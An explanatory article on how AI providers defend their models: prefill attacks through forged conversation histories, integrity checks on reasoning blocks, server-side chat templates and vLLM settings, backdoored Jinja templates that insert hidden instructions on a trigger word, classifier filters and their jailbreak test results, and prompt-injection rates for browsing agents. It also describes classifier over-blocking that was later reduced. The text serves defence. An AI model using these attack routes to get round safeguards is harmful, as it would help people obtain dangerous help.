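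Anthropic has withdrawn partial-turn prefill, but full-turn prefill still works. In a full-turn prefill, the caller sends a false conversation history in which the model has already helped with something harmful, then asks the model to continue. The service still accepts assistant messages anywhere except at the end of the conversation, because ordinary applications send the model's real replies back with every new request.

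Anthropic tested full-turn prefill as part of an automated audit of Opus 4.6. A version of Claude Opus 4.5 without the usual safety training played the other side of each conversation and could insert harmful turns in the tested model's name. It ran about 770 scenarios three times on each tested model and scored the results. Opus 4.6 was slightly less susceptible than Opus 4.5, and Anthropic describes it as less vulnerable than other models, but still vulnerable. The scores are averages that combine how often a model misbehaves with how badly, so they cannot be converted into an attack success rate.

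In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is slightly more susceptible to prefill than Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic published no score for partial-turn prefill on Opus 4.6. The auditing model could still use the technique because it had internal access, but Anthropic told the scoring model that behaviour produced this way was not an opportunity for real misuse. That makes sense for a test of the public service. The evidence therefore supports the rule that rejects prefills, but it leaves open whether Opus 4.6 would resist one that reached it.

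Other providers set their own rules. OpenAI's Model Spec also permits invented assistant replies. Jiang and colleagues' 2024 prefill tests are too old to show what OpenAI's and Google's services accept now. A developer can check any service by sending one harmless request that ends with a half-finished assistant sentence. Prefill works if the reply completes the sentence, but if the reply starts afresh, the server has probably closed the unfinished message and opened a new turn.

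### A similar rule for the model's reasoning

In 2026 Anthropic also restricted changes to the conversation around a model's reasoning, for a different stated purpose. Claude's interface returns the reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the developer's software sends back with the next request for the model to use. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could edit the text before such a block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. People who copy models without permission do this on a large scale to collect training data, which the company calls illicit distillation.

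The service now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the service returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that option. The check applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

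Honest developers also edit conversations, for example to summarise old messages or change the available tools, and they may have to adapt their software. Anthropic offers ways to make both kinds of edit without breaking the check.

The rule does not prevent full-turn prefill. It protects the messages before a thinking block, and a caller who invents a history can leave thinking blocks out.

### Keeping the template on the server

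A service can prevent template mismatch by never letting the caller write the template. Anthropic's first interface, Text Completions, took a single string in which the developer typed the role labels. Its successor, Messages, takes a list of messages, each with a role and content, and has a separate field for the system prompt. Anthropic removed Text Completions from its Python library in August 2026.

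Let $M$ be the caller's list of messages and $t(M)$ the sequence that the provider's template makes from it. The model always receives

$$t(M) \oplus b \oplus r_2,$$

where $b \oplus r_2$ again opens the assistant's turn. The caller chooses $M$ and nothing else. A mismatch attack would have to replace $t$, and a prefill would have to add text after $r_2$. The second is impossible only if the service also refuses or closes an unfinished assistant message, as Anthropic's now does.

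An attacker can still exploit $M$ through forged markers in a message or through the roles, which the caller assigns. The server's tokenizer has to encode forged markers as ordinary text. Since Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic has allowed developers to place system messages after a user's turn. An application that forwards a complete list written by its users would let them write system messages, so it should build the list itself and put their text only in user messages.

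Companies that serve open-weight models have to set up the same protection themselves. The serving program vLLM has a chat interface that takes a list of messages and applies the template from the model's files, or another that the operator names when starting the server. A request can include its own template, but recent versions of vLLM reject it unless the operator has turned on an option to trust such templates.

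That default blocks only one route of attack. Another field in a chat request makes vLLM continue the last message, which allows an attacker to prefill the model's reply. A separate completions interface accepts raw text or token IDs and applies no chat template. An operator who opens the server to strangers should therefore put a small program in front of it that forwards only the message list and a few harmless settings, and blocks the completions interface.

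### Checking a template that comes with a model

Keeping the template on the server helps only if the template is sound. Downloaded models usually come with one, in a separate file or in the weights file. It is a short program in the templating language Jinja, with conditions and loops, so it can do more than add role markers. A malicious template could check the user's message for a certain word and, if it appears, add a hidden instruction to the system turn. The weights would be identical to the developer's, and tests without the trigger word would not reveal the problem.

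An attacker can also use a template to attack the computer that runs it. Serving programs normally run templates in a sandbox, which limits what the template's code can reach. A security flaw disclosed in 2024 affected llama-cpp-python, a popular library for running models. The library ran templates from model files without a sandbox, so opening a malicious model file could execute the attacker's code.

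The simplest check is to compare the template with the one in the developer's repository. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, shows whether two copies are identical. Many people download converted or compressed copies made by third parties, whose templates sometimes differ for good reasons, such as a corrected error, so someone has to read the differences. Conditions that depend on a message's wording are suspicious, as is any fixed text that the model's documentation doesn't explain. Tool instructions and the current date are common and harmless.

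An operator can also run a set of test conversations through both templates and compare the resulting tokens. The set should include long conversations, tool calls, empty system prompts and messages that quote role markers. This catches accidental errors well but is a poor way to find a hidden trigger, because the tests would have to contain the trigger word. The operator can then save the approved file and configure the server to use it, so that a later download cannot replace it unnoticed.

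### Classifiers for input and output

A message list in perfect order can still contain a harmful request. Providers therefore run classifiers alongside the model. An input classifier $g_{\text{in}}$ estimates how likely the request $m$ is to be harmful, and an output classifier $g_{\text{out}}$ does the same for the reply so far, $y_{1:k}$. The server stops the exchange if

$$g_{\text{in}}(m) > \lambda_{\text{in}} \quad \text{or} \quad g_{\text{out}}(m, y_{1:k}) > \lambda_{\text{out}} \text{ for some } k.$$

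The thresholds $\lambda$ set the balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

These checks judge content regardless of format, so the output classifier evaluates a harmful answer the same way whether or not the attacker broke the template or supplied a prefill. The attacker has to get past both the model and the classifier, which have different weaknesses. However, a classifier is often a language model with its own template, so the software has to insert the text under review as data. Otherwise, forged markers could mislead the classifier too.

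### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example of a provider's filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a written list of what a model may and may not help with. It allows questions about household chemicals, for example, and forbids instructions for chemical weapons. A language model used the list to write both allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and the researchers had these translated and disguised in the style of known jailbreaks. They then trained two classifiers on this data, one for input and one for output. The output classifier updates its score at every token, so the server can stop a reply partway through.

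On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

Human testers had earlier spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. In February 2025, Anthropic put a later version online as a public challenge. Four of 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% figure therefore applies only to prepared attacks, and determined people can do better.

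*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two ways of getting around the first system. An attacker could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to put together, or have the model answer in code words that a classifier can't interpret from the reply alone. The newer system evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it.

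Reading the whole conversation takes more computing, so the researchers used two stages, much like the Gemini system described earlier. The first stage uses little computing and screens all traffic, passing only suspicious exchanges to a second classifier that uses more. They also added linear probes on the model's activations. The complete system used about a fortieth of the computing that the second classifier would need by itself. It refused 0.05% of production traffic, and human testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

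In a million harmless conversations, a rate of 0.38% means 3,800 extra refusals, and a rate of 0.05% means 500. The two rates come from different traffic, so the comparison is rough, but the reduction is large. Both systems cover only the subjects in their constitutions. For every other kind of harm, the provider has to rely on the model's training or build more classifiers.

### False alarms in recent products

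Anthropic has since added classifiers for more subjects, and false alarms became a problem again. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, describes new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work on frontier AI models. When one of them triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older Opus model answers instead and the app tells the user, so a false alarm there results in a weaker answer rather than none. Developers who use the API get a refusal that names the category, unless they have asked for the same kind of fallback.

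Anthropic acknowledged that it had put coverage before precision to launch sooner. By August it had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, though virology and toxicology stayed restricted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

Providers can retrain a classifier faster than the model it protects. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls on Fable 5 was blocked by a new classifier "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers a single known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block others.

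### Safeguards against prompt injection

Providers also put safeguards around agents that read web pages. Anthropic tested its safeguards on 389 browsing scenarios, giving an adaptive attacker ten attempts at each. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded against models in their standard thinking mode.

| Model | No added safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Updated safeguards |
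|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.83 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.20 | 1.03 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.36 | 1.54 | 2.06 |

The safeguards helped the weakest model, Sonnet 4.5, the most, cutting the attacker's success rate from nearly half of the scenarios to about 2%. The updated safeguards let through slightly more attacks than the earlier ones, consistent with two extra scenarios per model, but raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. Anthropic evidently judged this a worthwhile tradeoff, which seems reasonable with numbers this small.

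But ten attempts is a low limit. In a separate test, agents operated a computer through its screen and faced a stronger attacker. With the new safeguards, 10% of attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded at the first attempt, and 64.3% succeeded when the attacker had 200 attempts. Extended thinking lowered the second figure only to 57.1%. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use, because the test was a simplified scenario in which the agent could always come across the injection. Even so, a provider should probably combine such safeguards with a limit on repeated attempts. That limit is easier to enforce when the attacker needs an account than when the attacker can keep rewriting a web page.

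### Why open weights escape all of this

Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave out all of these measures because they are software outside the model. A developer can publish a good classifier with the weights, and honest companies may use it, but a person who wants harmful answers will not run it.

A provider's safeguards can be separate from the model itself. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anyone who held the weights could run the model without Fable's safeguards and without applying for access.

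A closed model is safe from chat-template attacks only while its weights stay secret. In the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic wrote that a determined attempt by a sophisticated, well-funded state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.
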